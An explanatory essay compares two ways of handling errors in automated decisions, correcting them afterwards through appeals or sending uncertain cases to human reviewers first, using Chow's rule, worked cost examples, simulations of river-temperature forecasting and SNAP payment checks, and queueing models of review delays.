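# Automating every decision and correcting errors later, or sending uncertain cases to human review first: costs, errors and delays

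## The two designs and the terms for comparing them

Benefits agencies, insurers, tax offices and online platforms often have more cases to decide than their staff can read. In an extreme example, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month (cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng, 2024). These organisations use a model, which is software that predicts the right outcome from the contents of the case file, and the model gets some cases wrong.

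An organisation can handle those errors in two basic ways. Under after-the-fact correction, a machine decides every case immediately, and the organisation reverses errors later through appeals, audits or complaints. Under selective prior review, the machine decides the cases in which its confidence is high, and a person decides the rest before any decision on them takes effect.

Both designs involve people, so the phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the phrase covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They instead classify arrangements by the person's causal role. A person can be a gate, without whom no decision is issued, or a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. More relevant here, they class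 a batch of decisions held for a day of review before release as live supervision, because the reviewer can step in before any decision takes effect.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It uses "human involvement" for what people do while a decision is being made and "human intervention" for what they do after a machine has made it.

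### One claim, two routes

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims help with her rent. She earns little enough to qualify, but one of her payslips includes a single payment of back pay, which the model counts as her regular wage. It predicts "refuse" and estimates a 30% chance that this is wrong.

Under after-the-fact correction, the machine refuses her claim the same day, with immediate effect, and she is notified by letter. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, uses such letters to tell claimants that the decision was automatic and how to appeal. The claimant is then the person best placed to notice the error. An auditor might also find it, but only if her file is in the sample. Otherwise, the refusal stands unless she objects, in which case an official reads the payslip and reverses the decision. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation has one month to act on such a request, or three if it is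 complex. A claimant who takes six weeks to object could therefore wait until about week ten for an answer, or week nineteen in a complex case, while her rent is still due.

Under selective prior review, the agency sets a threshold in advance, say a 10% chance of error. The estimated chance of error on her claim is above that, so the system issues no decision and her file goes into a queue. Three weeks later an official opens it, notices the back pay and grants the claim. She doesn't have to complain, and never learns that the model would have refused her claim. But she waits three weeks, as does everyone else in the queue, including the people whose claims the model had assessed correctly.

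Now suppose the model instead puts the chance of error at 5%. The machine refuses her at once and no official looks at the file. If the agency offers only prior review, she is worse off than under the first design because she cannot contest the refusal.

Deferral can depend on a legal test instead of a statistical score. Finnish law permits an automated decision if the matter needs no case-specific consideration, or if a member of staff has already done that part, according to *Automated decision-making* by the pension insurer Varma. German social law has a comparable rule. *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024) explains that an authority may fully automate a decision if nothing in the individual case calls for an official to handle it. Such rules catch cases that need discretion, but they might not catch the payslip, which looks like routine arithmetic.

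### Terms that are easy to confuse

Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides without a person, and deferral means sending a case from the machine to a human reviewer. If an agency receives 1,000 claims and the machine decides 800, coverage is 80% and the agency has deferred 200. Coverage is not accuracy. Suppose 16 of those 800 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 2% among the cases the machine kept. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the two quantities:

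$$\phi = P[s(X)=1], \qquad R = E[\,\ell(f(X),Y) \mid s(X)=1\,]$$

Here s(X) equals 1 when the machine keeps case X, f(X) is the machine's decision and Y the correct one. The loss ℓ can be set to 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Coverage is φ, and R is the error rate among the cases the machine kept. A stricter threshold can lower R, but it also lowers φ, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) points out, so a 2% error rate means little until one knows the coverage behind it. (Where to put the threshold is a question of costs, which a classic result called Chow's rule addresses.)

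A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right about a case. The scores are calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. If the model gives 100 claims a 10% chance of error and 30 are wrong, it is overconfident, and the agency's threshold will not limit errors to the rate the agency expects. A perfectly calibrated model can still be no help in choosing which claims to defer, for example if it gives every claim the same 10% chance of error and is wrong on a tenth of them.

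Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on which outcome counts as positive. In a benefit claim the positive outcome is a grant, so paying someone who does not qualify is a false positive and refusing someone who does is a false negative. In fraud detection the labels are reversed because the positive outcome is an accusation, so accusing an innocent person is a false positive. The distinction matters for correction because people whom the agency wrongly refuses have a reason to appeal, while people whom it wrongly pays do not.

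A temporary error is a wrong decision that does harm before the organisation reverses it. A lasting error is one that nobody corrects. The woman with the payslip suffers a temporary error if she objects and wins in week ten. Her neighbour, who got the same letter but did not object, suffers a lasting one. Reversing a temporary error may not undo its harm. For example, back payment in week ten does not undo an eviction in week eight.

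The appeal rate is the share of decisions that the people affected challenge. The reversal rate is the share of those challenges that succeed. Neither is the error rate, but news coverage often confuses them. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth led to reports of an algorithm with a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and neither rate can be used to tell which. Even the 180 reversals don't all prove an error, since an appellant can submit documents that the first decision-maker never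 had.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows the same gap. In fiscal year 2026 its higher-level reviewers sent back 35% of the decisions they received, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, while accuracy in the department's own quality sample was close to 94%. The figures are compatible because the first covers only veterans who objected, while the second scores each medical condition separately in a sample that also includes approvals.

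Reviewer accuracy is the share of deferred cases that the reviewer decides correctly. An official may be right on 97% of all claims but on only 85% of those the machine deferred (170 of 200), because the machine decides the easy claims itself. The 85% is the relevant figure for selective prior review.

### How each design fails

Correcting errors later depends on someone noticing an error and acting on it. For example, the VA tracks evidence-gathering errors only when a veteran appeals, so it doesn't count those in unchallenged files. However, human raters still make the final decisions at the VA, and the department denies that its automated tool causes these errors. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) favour involving people only on appeal, but they accept that an appeals process may go unused or serve mostly sophisticated or well-resourced people.

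People also need information to notice an error. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. A one-line refusal does not give them that information. If the letter had told the claimant which monthly income the agency assumed, she would have quickly seen the mistake.

Audits cover people who do not complain, but they tend to correct the system rather than individual decisions. If a supervisor reads last week's logs and adjusts the model, later claimants benefit, but someone still has to reopen last week's refusals. Under the ICO's draft, spot checks do not count as human intervention because the person affected does not initiate them.

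Selective prior review, by contrast, typically fails when the machine is confident but wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls a wrong decision above the confidence threshold a "silent" failure. The 16 errors among the 800 claims above are of this kind, and better reviewers would not catch any of them because these claims never reach review. The agency can raise the threshold, but then more people wait in the queue, including those whose files the model got right. When reviewers are few, the cost of deferring one more case also depends on how many files are already waiting, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this in its model.

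Human review can fail if reviewers stop questioning the system's output. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyzes the hazards of Avola, a benefits tool whose official description leaves the final decision to caseworkers. If caseworkers come to treat its output as objective, their review will not stop wrongful denials. This scenario comes from a hazard analysis, not an observed failure, but the worry is widespread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, which turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

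Prior review can still reduce errors. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested it on photographs of the eye that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors working alone erred on roughly 5.5% of images and the algorithm on 4%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and a great many on a small group of others. Giving doctors the right share of the images lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, below that of either doctors or the algorithm alone.

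Two details of that result matter for benefit claims. Raghu and colleagues ranked images by the expected human error minus the expected machine error, so an image that both doctors and the machine were likely to misread did not necessarily get priority for human review. Part of the gain also came from using the time saved on easy images to have several doctors read each deferred one. An agency that uses automation to cut staff would lose that part of the gain.

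### Designs in between

Few real systems are pure examples of either design, and the combinations differ in what happens to a person while the case is open.

- Appeals can follow prior review. The Finnish Legal Register Centre describes this in *Automated decision-making*: a matter that fails the conditions for automation goes to a person, and anyone who receives an automated refusal can apply for an administrative review. This closes the dead end in the 5% version of the rent claim.
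- A provisional decision takes effect at once while human review of the case is pending. In the moderation practice that Lykouris and Weng describe, the platform removes posts above an upper threshold of expected harm and keeps those below a lower one, and posts in between go to reviewers. In their own model a post that joins the queue also gets an immediate decision to stay up or come down, so the choice of default matters. An agency that provisionally pays may later have to reclaim money from someone who has spent it.
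- With a veto window, the decision waits for a fixed time and then goes through unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux class this as a switch, even though it looks much like an approval step: if the reviewer is ill that day, the refusal goes out anyway.
- Automation can be one-sided. Finnish Customs lets software settle certain requests for review in the customer's favour, while an official issues every adverse decision. No one loses such a review to a machine, though a wrong approval may pass unseen.
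- A second program can choose the cases for review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a bias-checking tool with two modes. One works through a past period's decisions in a batch and produces a ranked list for an auditor. The other sends a suspect rejection to a person before it becomes final. The software is the same in both, and only the second spares the applicant a wrong rejection in the first place.
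- An organisation can also sort whole classes of decision by what is at stake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades federal decisions on four levels, from effects that are reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. At the lower levels a machine may decide alone, and at the higher ones a person must make the final decision.

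### What the comparison turns on

Reversibility comes first, because correcting an error later does little good if what was lost can't be restored. Large failures in benefits systems show what a late reversal can and cannot repair. Visibility, meaning whether the people affected can notice an error, is a separate matter. A refused claimant sees the refusal but may not see the error in it. Comparing appeal records with random audits of all decisions shows how many errors go unreported.

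Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy on hard cases in controlled experiments, provided they use the cases a machine would actually defer. They can study capacity through queueing theory, which predicts how waiting times grow as reviewers approach their limit, and by observing organisations that switched from one design to the other. Comparing errors with weeks of delay on a single scale requires weighting them by their stakes. Courts, legislators and survey respondents have all assigned such weights, but they do not all give a wrongful refusal the same weight.

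## The expected cost of each design, with a worked example

In the rent example, the agency sent a claim to an official when the model's estimated chance of error was above 10%. Whether 10% is a sensible threshold depends on the costs of a review and of a mistake. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked this out for a machine that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the equipment made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a cost to each type of error, each rejection and each correct reading, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost.

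### Chow's rule

Let r be the machine's chance of error on a particular case, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of sending the case to a reviewer who is always right. If the machine decides, the expected cost is rL. If it defers, the cost is c. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

$$rL > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > \frac{c}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit to his follow-up paper of 1970. The total cost is a sum over cases, so choosing the cheaper action for each case also gives the lowest total. (This assumes that deferring one case doesn't make another more expensive, which is false once files have to queue.)

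By the same rule, an agency that sends a case to review once the chance of error reaches 10% is acting as if a wrong decision cost ten times as much as a review. That ratio seems low for a rent claim, where a wrong decision could make someone lose their home.

For a decision with two outcomes, the rule becomes two thresholds. If p is the model's estimate that a claimant qualifies, the chance of error is p for a refusal and 1 − p for a grant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1 and works through the case c = 0.2. With these values, the machine would grant a benefits claim when p is above 0.8, refuse it when p is below 0.2 and defer everything in between. Claims at 0.88 and 0.96 would both be granted, so the model's estimates must be accurate near the thresholds, but elsewhere they only have to fall on the correct side.

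Inaccurate probability estimates are harmful near the thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agency might need separate thresholds if its model is overconfident about refusals but not about grants.

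*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, in its account of Chow's 1970 result, that lowering the threshold has diminishing returns. The next cases to defer are those at the threshold, and their chance of error equals the threshold. If the reviewer is always right, preventing one more error takes about four more reviews at a threshold of 25% and about twenty at 5%.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

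Real reviewers get some cases wrong, and a wrong review does as much harm as a wrong automatic decision. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add this to the cost of deferral. If reviewers are right with probability a, and both kinds of error cost the same, deferral is cheaper when

$$rL > c + (1-a)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > \frac{c}{L} + (1-a).$$

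Each percentage point of reviewer error raises the threshold by a percentage point. Suppose a review costs 5% as much as an error. With perfect reviewers, the agency should defer every case with more than a 5% chance of error. If reviewers are right 85% of the time, it should defer only cases above 20%. An official would still review the case of the woman with the back pay, which has a 30% chance of error. If reviewers were right only 55% of the time, the threshold would be 50% and no case would be worth deferring, because in a two-way decision the model's top answer is wrong at most half the time.

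A simpler question is when review improves accuracy at all, leaving its cost aside. Yu and colleagues give a short proof. Let S be the set of deferred cases, s their share of all cases and r_S the machine's average error rate on them. Outside S the machine makes the same decisions as before, so nothing changes. Inside S the machine would have been right with probability 1 − r_S, while the reviewer is right with probability a. Overall accuracy therefore changes by

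$$s\,[\,a-(1-r_S)\,],$$

which is positive if and only if a > 1 − r_S. In words, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer beats the machine on the deferred cases. The machine's accuracy on the whole caseload is irrelevant. This usually helps the case for review, since the machine defers what it finds hard. But people might find the same cases hard, and only experiments can tell how accurate they are on them.

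Average accuracy also doesn't show who gains and who loses from review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, wants organisations to record separately the machine errors that a reviewer corrects, those that a reviewer accepts, and the correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changes. Suppose the machine would get 700 of 1,000 deferred cases right, and reviewers are right 85% of the time whether or not the machine would have been. They then correct 255 of the 300 machine errors but wrongly change 105 of the 700 correct decisions. Errors fall from 300 to 150, but the people affected by those 105 changes would have been better off with the machine's decision.

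### Unequal errors and limited staff

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. In the version of the rule that Yu and colleagues use, deferral is cheaper when

$$r\,L_{\text{machine}} > c + (1-a)\,[\,p\,L_{\text{refusal}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{payment}}\,].$$

L_refusal is the cost of a wrongful refusal, and L_payment is the cost of a wrongful payment. L_machine is the cost if the machine's decision is wrong, which is L_refusal if it refused the claim and L_payment if it approved it. If the reviewer makes a mistake, it is a wrongful refusal with probability p, the chance that the claimant qualifies.

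For example, suppose that a wrongful refusal costs 100, a wrongful payment 10 and a review 5, and that reviewers make no mistakes. The highest acceptable chance of error without review is then 5/100, or 5%, for a refusal and 5/10, or 50%, for a payment. So the machine should refuse only when the claimant has less than a 5% chance of qualifying, pay whenever that chance is above 50%, and leave the rest to an official. This comes close to the one-sided automation at Finnish Customs.

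An agency might also consider a machine's error worse than a person's, because it is harder to find or because the public objects to it more. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the cost of machine errors by a factor λ. However large λ is, the images that the algorithm never misread should stay with the machine, because their cost of machine error is zero and remains zero when multiplied by λ.

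Managers often don't know c, but they do know how many files their staff can read. Chow considered this version of the problem, in which the system minimises errors for a given rejection rate. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy is a threshold on r, with a possible coin toss for cases exactly at the threshold, whether an organisation sets a price per review, a ceiling on the error rate among automatic decisions or a minimum coverage. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that a cap on the share of deferred cases has the same solution as some fixed cost per deferral, which economists call a shadow price. If the last file that fits into the schedule saves 8 units after all costs, one more review is worth about 8 units to the agency.

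When some errors are worse than others and reviewers make mistakes, cases should be ranked by expected savings instead of r alone. Yu and colleagues calculate these savings by subtracting the right side of their inequality from the left for each case. They defer up to k cases, starting with the largest difference and stopping if it falls below zero. Each additional review is therefore expected to save no more than the one before it.

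In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) apply the budget version to two thresholds on p. If the goal is accuracy and reviewers are perfect, the value of a review is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 0.5. The agency should therefore review the cases nearest 0.5 until the budget runs out. If the agency instead aims for a high F1 score, a common measure that combines missed positives and false positives but ignores correct negatives, the machine's best cut-off is generally below 0.5, and the zone for human review also moves.

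Muric and Minton's simulation of 10,000 cases also shows the risk of choosing an objective that ignores some errors. They count how many deserving cases get a positive decision, and report that this number depends much less on the upper threshold than on the lower one. By their formula, it can't depend on the upper threshold at all. The machine approves deserving cases just above that threshold, and the reviewer, who is assumed to be perfect, approves those just below it. Moving the threshold changes only the number of undeserving cases approved, which the objective doesn't count, so an agency that used this measure would see no benefit from checking approvals.

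### Ten thousand cases

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 cases over ten days. If the machine decided them all, it would get 500 wrong, including 300 of the 1,000 cases it is least certain about. An error that is never reversed costs 100 units, and each review or appeal costs 5. Each day that someone spends waiting for a decision, or under a wrong decision that is later reversed, costs 1.

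Under after-the-fact correction, the machine decides every case. Suppose 40% of the people who get a wrong decision appeal, 80% of those appeals succeed, and each reversal takes 20 days. Then 200 people appeal and 160 win, which leaves 340 lasting errors. These errors cost 34,000 and the appeals cost 1,000. The 160 people who win each spend 20 days under a wrong decision, which adds 3,200. The total is 38,200.

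Under selective prior review, officials read the 1,000 uncertain cases and decide 85% of them correctly, which leaves 150 errors. Each person waits 0.1 day on average. The machine makes another 200 errors in the cases it decides. With no appeals, all 350 errors go uncorrected and cost 35,000. The reviews cost 5,000 and the waiting costs 100, so the total is 40,100.

The agency can also allow appeals against every decision, whether an official or the machine made it. Of the 350 people wronged, 140 then appeal and 112 win. That leaves 238 lasting errors and a total cost of 31,840.

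| Design | Lasting errors | Cost of lasting errors | Reviews and appeals | Days of wrong decisions or waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, no correction | 500 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| After-the-fact correction | 340 | 34,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 38,200 |
| Selective prior review | 350 | 35,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 40,100 |
| Prior review with appeals | 238 | 23,800 | 5,700 | 2,340 | 31,840 |

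The two pure designs give similar results, but they correct different people's errors, so combining them does much better than using either alone. Appeals remove 32% of errors in both the uncertain cases (96 of 300) and the confident ones (64 of 200). Prior review removes a net 150 errors among the uncertain cases and none among the confident ones.

All of this assumes that only wronged people appeal. If people with correct decisions also appeal and lose, each appeal costs another 5, and 380 such appeals (4% of the 9,500 correct decisions) would cancel the advantage of correcting errors later over prior review alone. The 40% is also an average over both kinds of error. If half the errors were overpayments, which hardly anyone reports, about 80% of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal to reach 40% overall.

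The ranking of the pure designs changes easily:

- If only 10% of wronged people appeal, after-the-fact correction leaves 460 lasting errors and costs 47,050. It is cheaper than prior review only when the appeal rate is above about 34%, and agencies rarely know the appeal rate among wrong decisions.
- If reversals take longer than about 32 days, prior review is cheaper. In the rent example the reversal came in week ten. At 70 days, after-the-fact correction would cost 46,200.
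- Prior review leaves fewer lasting errors than after-the-fact correction only if reviewers are more than 86% accurate, and it costs less only above about 87%. The machine's accuracy on these cases is 70%, so reviewers can beat it by a wide margin and still do slightly worse than a good appeals process.
- Every additional day in the review queue adds 1,000 units. With the three-week wait of the rent example, even prior review with appeals would cost 52,740, more than using the machine with no correction at all. It beats appeals alone only while the average wait stays below about 6.5 days.

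I would be wary of concluding from these numbers that either pure design is generally better. Much depends on the cost assigned to a day's wait, and the example uses the same figure for a day of uncertainty as for a day under a wrongful refusal.

### How appeals change the threshold

When appeals exist, a machine error no longer costs 100 on average, because the agency may reverse it. Let q be the appeal rate among wronged people, w the share of their appeals that succeed, k the cost of an appeal, T the days until reversal and d the cost of a day. The expected cost of an error is

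$$C = qk + qwdT + (1-qw)L = 2 + 6.4 + 68 = 76.4.$$

Multiplying by the 500 machine errors gives the 38,200 in the table.

C replaces L in Chow's rule. A review in the example costs 5.1, including the wait, so with perfect reviewers the threshold rises from 5.1% to 6.7%. With reviewers who are 85% accurate, it rises from 20.1% to 21.7%, provided that people can also appeal against the reviewers' mistakes. An agency with a working appeals process should therefore let the machine decide somewhat more cases on its own. Prior review still saves 6,360 when people can appeal, compared with 9,900 when they can't.

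The average cost of 76.4 per error is wrong for most of the people it covers. An error still costs 100 for someone who would never appeal, and the average is 94.1 for a group with a 10% appeal rate. An agency that raises its threshold because appeals exist therefore shifts risk onto the people least likely to appeal. It could instead set lower thresholds for types of cases in which few people appeal, but it would have to estimate appeal rates among wrong decisions.

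### Harm that a reversal cannot repair

The formula counts only the harm done before an error is reversed, which is too optimistic if the claimant has lost her home in the meantime. If each reversed error also leaves permanent damage worth H, its cost rises from 20 to 20 + H. In the example, pure prior review has the lower expected cost once H exceeds about 12, roughly an eighth of the cost of a lasting error. At H = 80, a reversed error costs as much as a lasting one, and after-the-fact correction costs 51,000, which is 1,000 more than having no appeals.

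*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines reversibility for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by sending messages, editing files or making payments. It calls an action reversible if another action can restore exactly the state that existed before it, and irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation would cost too much. According to the paper, an agent can always roll back its own information but can only partly roll back changes in the outside world. Likewise, a benefits agency can correct an error in its database in seconds but cannot undo an eviction that the error caused.

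*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best argument I know of for acting first and checking later. It argues that people find it hard to judge whether code will do what they want, but much easier to judge the result, so software should act, show the result and offer an undo button. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the paper proposes limiting the possible damage by restricting what the software may do. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the software access to their bank account.

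The argument fits the rent claim in one respect, because the claimant knows her own income and an official reading the file beforehand may not. But the person who sees the result must be able to recognise an error in it, which is difficult with a one-line refusal. Patil and colleagues also accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report, and an eligibility decision seems to me closer to an audit report than to a cake. They describe a working design but report no measurements of how well people check results.

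Their design also shows the drawbacks of a dependable undo. They offer two methods for databases. In the first, a language model writes a command to reverse each action. Other users can keep working, but the command may not do what it should. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user confirms it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the change can be reversed, but it slows the system down and can keep other users waiting. It is also close to prior review, since the change isn't final until a person approves it.

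Outside such controlled settings, undo is uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined and finds that undoing an external effect, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools available to agents by how reversible their effects are. In experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether the software had saved the earlier state, what had changed since and which recovery route the user took, so an action that is reversible at first can become irreversible later.

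They also tested a combination of the two designs, in which a person approves only the actions that the classification marks as hard to undo. On recorded runs of agents, this guard stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could attribute one to an attack. A cruder rule, which only distinguished reading from writing, stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard required only nine more approvals. The sample of 29 is small, and the labels are still drafts. The one reviewer, who had AI assistance, approved 148 ratings, but only 75 of those matched the registry. Still, the result suggests that asking for approval based on how hard an action is to undo need not create much more work for reviewers.

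### A test on river temperatures

Yu and colleagues tested the cost rules on 29 years of records from the Columbia River in the north-western United States, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. Their model used weather and river flow to predict whether a given day would be too warm, and the rules determined whether to accept the prediction or ask an expert. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. These costs are illustrative and are measured in units of one expert review.

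On 1,208 test days from 2015 onwards, with perfect reviewers, Chow's rule cost 0.416 per day and sent 31% of days to review. The best fully automatic policy, which adjusted the model's cut-off to reflect the unequal costs, cost 0.596. Without that adjustment, automation cost about 2.6 per day, judging by the percentage savings in the paper. Most of the gain therefore came from adjusting the cut-off for the high cost of misses, and human review added a smaller improvement. Two older deferral rules, which reviewed 55% and 75% of days, cost 0.814 and 1.244, both more than the automatic policy with the adjusted cut-off.

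A more elaborate rule, which estimated the risk of error from six groups of signals, also did poorly. It ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but it cost 0.567 because it sent 44% of days to review. Misses were so costly that the review threshold for a day the model called safe was only a 1% risk of error, and there were few examples from which to estimate such small risks. With a deliberately overconfident model, the ranking reversed, and the elaborate rule cost 0.566 while Chow's rule cost 1.478. This agrees with the older warning about using Chow's rule when the probabilities are wrong.

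The break-even formula predicted that review under the elaborate rule would raise accuracy only if reviewers were right more than 93.05% of the time (a = 0.9305). The machine alone was right on 92.7% of days. Adding reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the combined figure to 91.3%, while adding reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Both changes were in the direction the formula predicted. However, the reviewers were simulated by a program that flipped the correct answer at random at the chosen error rate, so the test confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about human reviewers.

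The break-even point is high because the machine was about as accurate on the deferred days as on the others. The rule sent many days to review that were probably safe but would be very costly to get wrong. When errors have unequal costs, the deferred cases are not necessarily the hard ones, so reviewers have a smaller advantage in accuracy, although they may still prevent the errors that matter most. With reviewers who were only 70% accurate, the elaborate rule cost 1.994 per day, or 1.563 after the authors adjusted it for the reviewers' mistakes, compared with 0.596 for the best automatic policy.

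The model did much worse at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days. Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of those days to review. The model was often wrong with high confidence, and no confidence threshold could have fixed that reliably. The paper's safeguard detected that the data were unfamiliar and sent every day to an expert. This was safe, and with perfect reviewers it had the lowest cost at eight stations, but it ends automation until someone recalibrates the model.

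### A simulation of food-aid errors

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) studies review before payment in a real benefits programme. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of its benefit spending must cover at least 5% of the benefits itself. States are therefore considering a second check of selected cases before they pay. Caseworkers make the first decision, so the AI only selects cases for review.

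The simulation uses audits that states must conduct on a random sample of households, which record any errors in each case. It compares several ways of choosing what to check. In one, a risk model trained on the 2022 and 2023 audits ranks the 2024 cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search the top cases. In another, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In a combined method, reviewers check the flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then search the unflagged ones. No one has built the flagging system, so Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would catch 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors.

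He also assumed that searching one part of a file, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and corrects an existing error half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. A reviewer costs $40 an hour, of which the state pays $30 after federal reimbursement. A search therefore costs the state $5 and a flag check $2.50. Since 64% of flag checks lead to a correction, each correction from a flag costs about $3.90. If one in ten of the searched parts contained an error, each correction from an ordinary search would cost $100.

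Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, combined review brought 26 below it, risk-based review 25 and flags alone 19. Where both combined and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review cost a median of about seven times as much. Even if the agency knew exactly which cases contained an error, risk-based review would still cost three times as much, because reviewers would have to find the error within the file. In Chow's rule, the flags help mainly by lowering c, which makes it worthwhile to review cases with a smaller chance of error.

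When Chohlas-Wood lowered reviewers' success rate on real flags from 80% to 60%, combined review reached the target in 24 jurisdictions instead of 26. Lowering the machine's detection rate by the same amount left 25. If the machine misses every error in a file, an official may still search that file later, but if the official mishandles a flag, the case is closed, because flagged cases get no further search. Raising the success rate of ordinary searches to 80% brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit under both methods and reduced the cost ratio from about seven to 2.8.

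These results probably make prior review look better than it is. A simulated reviewer can fail to fix an error but can never make a correct decision wrong, so review cannot fall below the break-even point that Yu and colleagues derived. The simulation also leaves out the cost of building the system and any delay to households, and it lets each state pick the best set of checks with hindsight. The payment error rate treats a dollar overpaid and a dollar underpaid as equally bad, and the simulation doesn't measure wrongful denials, so a state could get below 6% without reducing the number of eligible families it refuses.

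## Waiting time when reviewers are scarce

Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost per review, which is roughly right for the official's time but not for the delay. Each file that joins the queue makes every file behind it wait longer, and the extra wait depends on how close the reviewers are to full capacity.

### The simplest queue

Suppose that deferred cases arrive at random, λ a day on average, and that an office reviews them one at a time in order of arrival and can finish μ a day on average. In the standard textbook model, which also assumes that the time per review varies randomly (with an exponential distribution), the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is

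$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

For an agency that defers 100 cases a day, small differences in capacity lead to very different waits:

- With capacity for 110 cases a day, the mean is 0.1 day, as in the 10,000-case example.
- With capacity for 101, it is one day.
- With capacity for 90, there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by ten cases a day. After 189 days it contains 1,890 files, and a new claimant has to wait three weeks, like the woman in the rent example.

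Cutting review capacity from 110 to 101, or about 8%, makes the wait ten times as long. The short wait depends on reviewers having nothing to do for 9% of the day, even though that idle time may look like waste.

The formula gives a long-run average. With capacity for 101 cases, a queue that starts empty takes roughly a year to settle near that average, so a manager who checks after a month will probably see shorter waits than the agency should plan for. With several reviewers, or reviews of more even length, the waiting times differ but still rise steeply as the caseload approaches capacity.

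The cost of one more deferral follows from Little's law, which states that the average number of cases in the system equals the arrival rate times the mean time each case spends there. Here that number is λ/(μ − λ), or 10 cases with capacity for 110 and 100 cases with capacity for 101. Its derivative,

$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2},$$

is the total waiting time that an additional case causes. With capacity for 110 this is 1.1 days, of which the case itself waits 0.1 and the other cases 1. With capacity for 101 it is 101 days, and other people bear 100 of them. If a review costs 5 and a day of waiting costs 1, as in the earlier example, one more deferral costs 6.1 in the less busy office and 106 in the busier one. A lasting error costs only 100, so the busier office should defer fewer cases even if its reviewers never make mistakes.

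### Surges and appeals

A fixed threshold can cause delays and leave review time unused even when it defers the right number of cases on average. Suppose an agency can review 110 cases a day. After a change in the rent rules, its threshold defers 140 cases a day for 20 days and then 90 a day for the next 80. The average is 100, for which the formula gives a wait of 0.1 day. But the backlog grows by 30 cases a day during the surge, reaches 600 and takes another 30 days to clear. Even with no random variation, the 10,000 deferred cases wait 1.5 days on average. In the last 50 days, the reviewers could check 1,000 more cases than the threshold defers.

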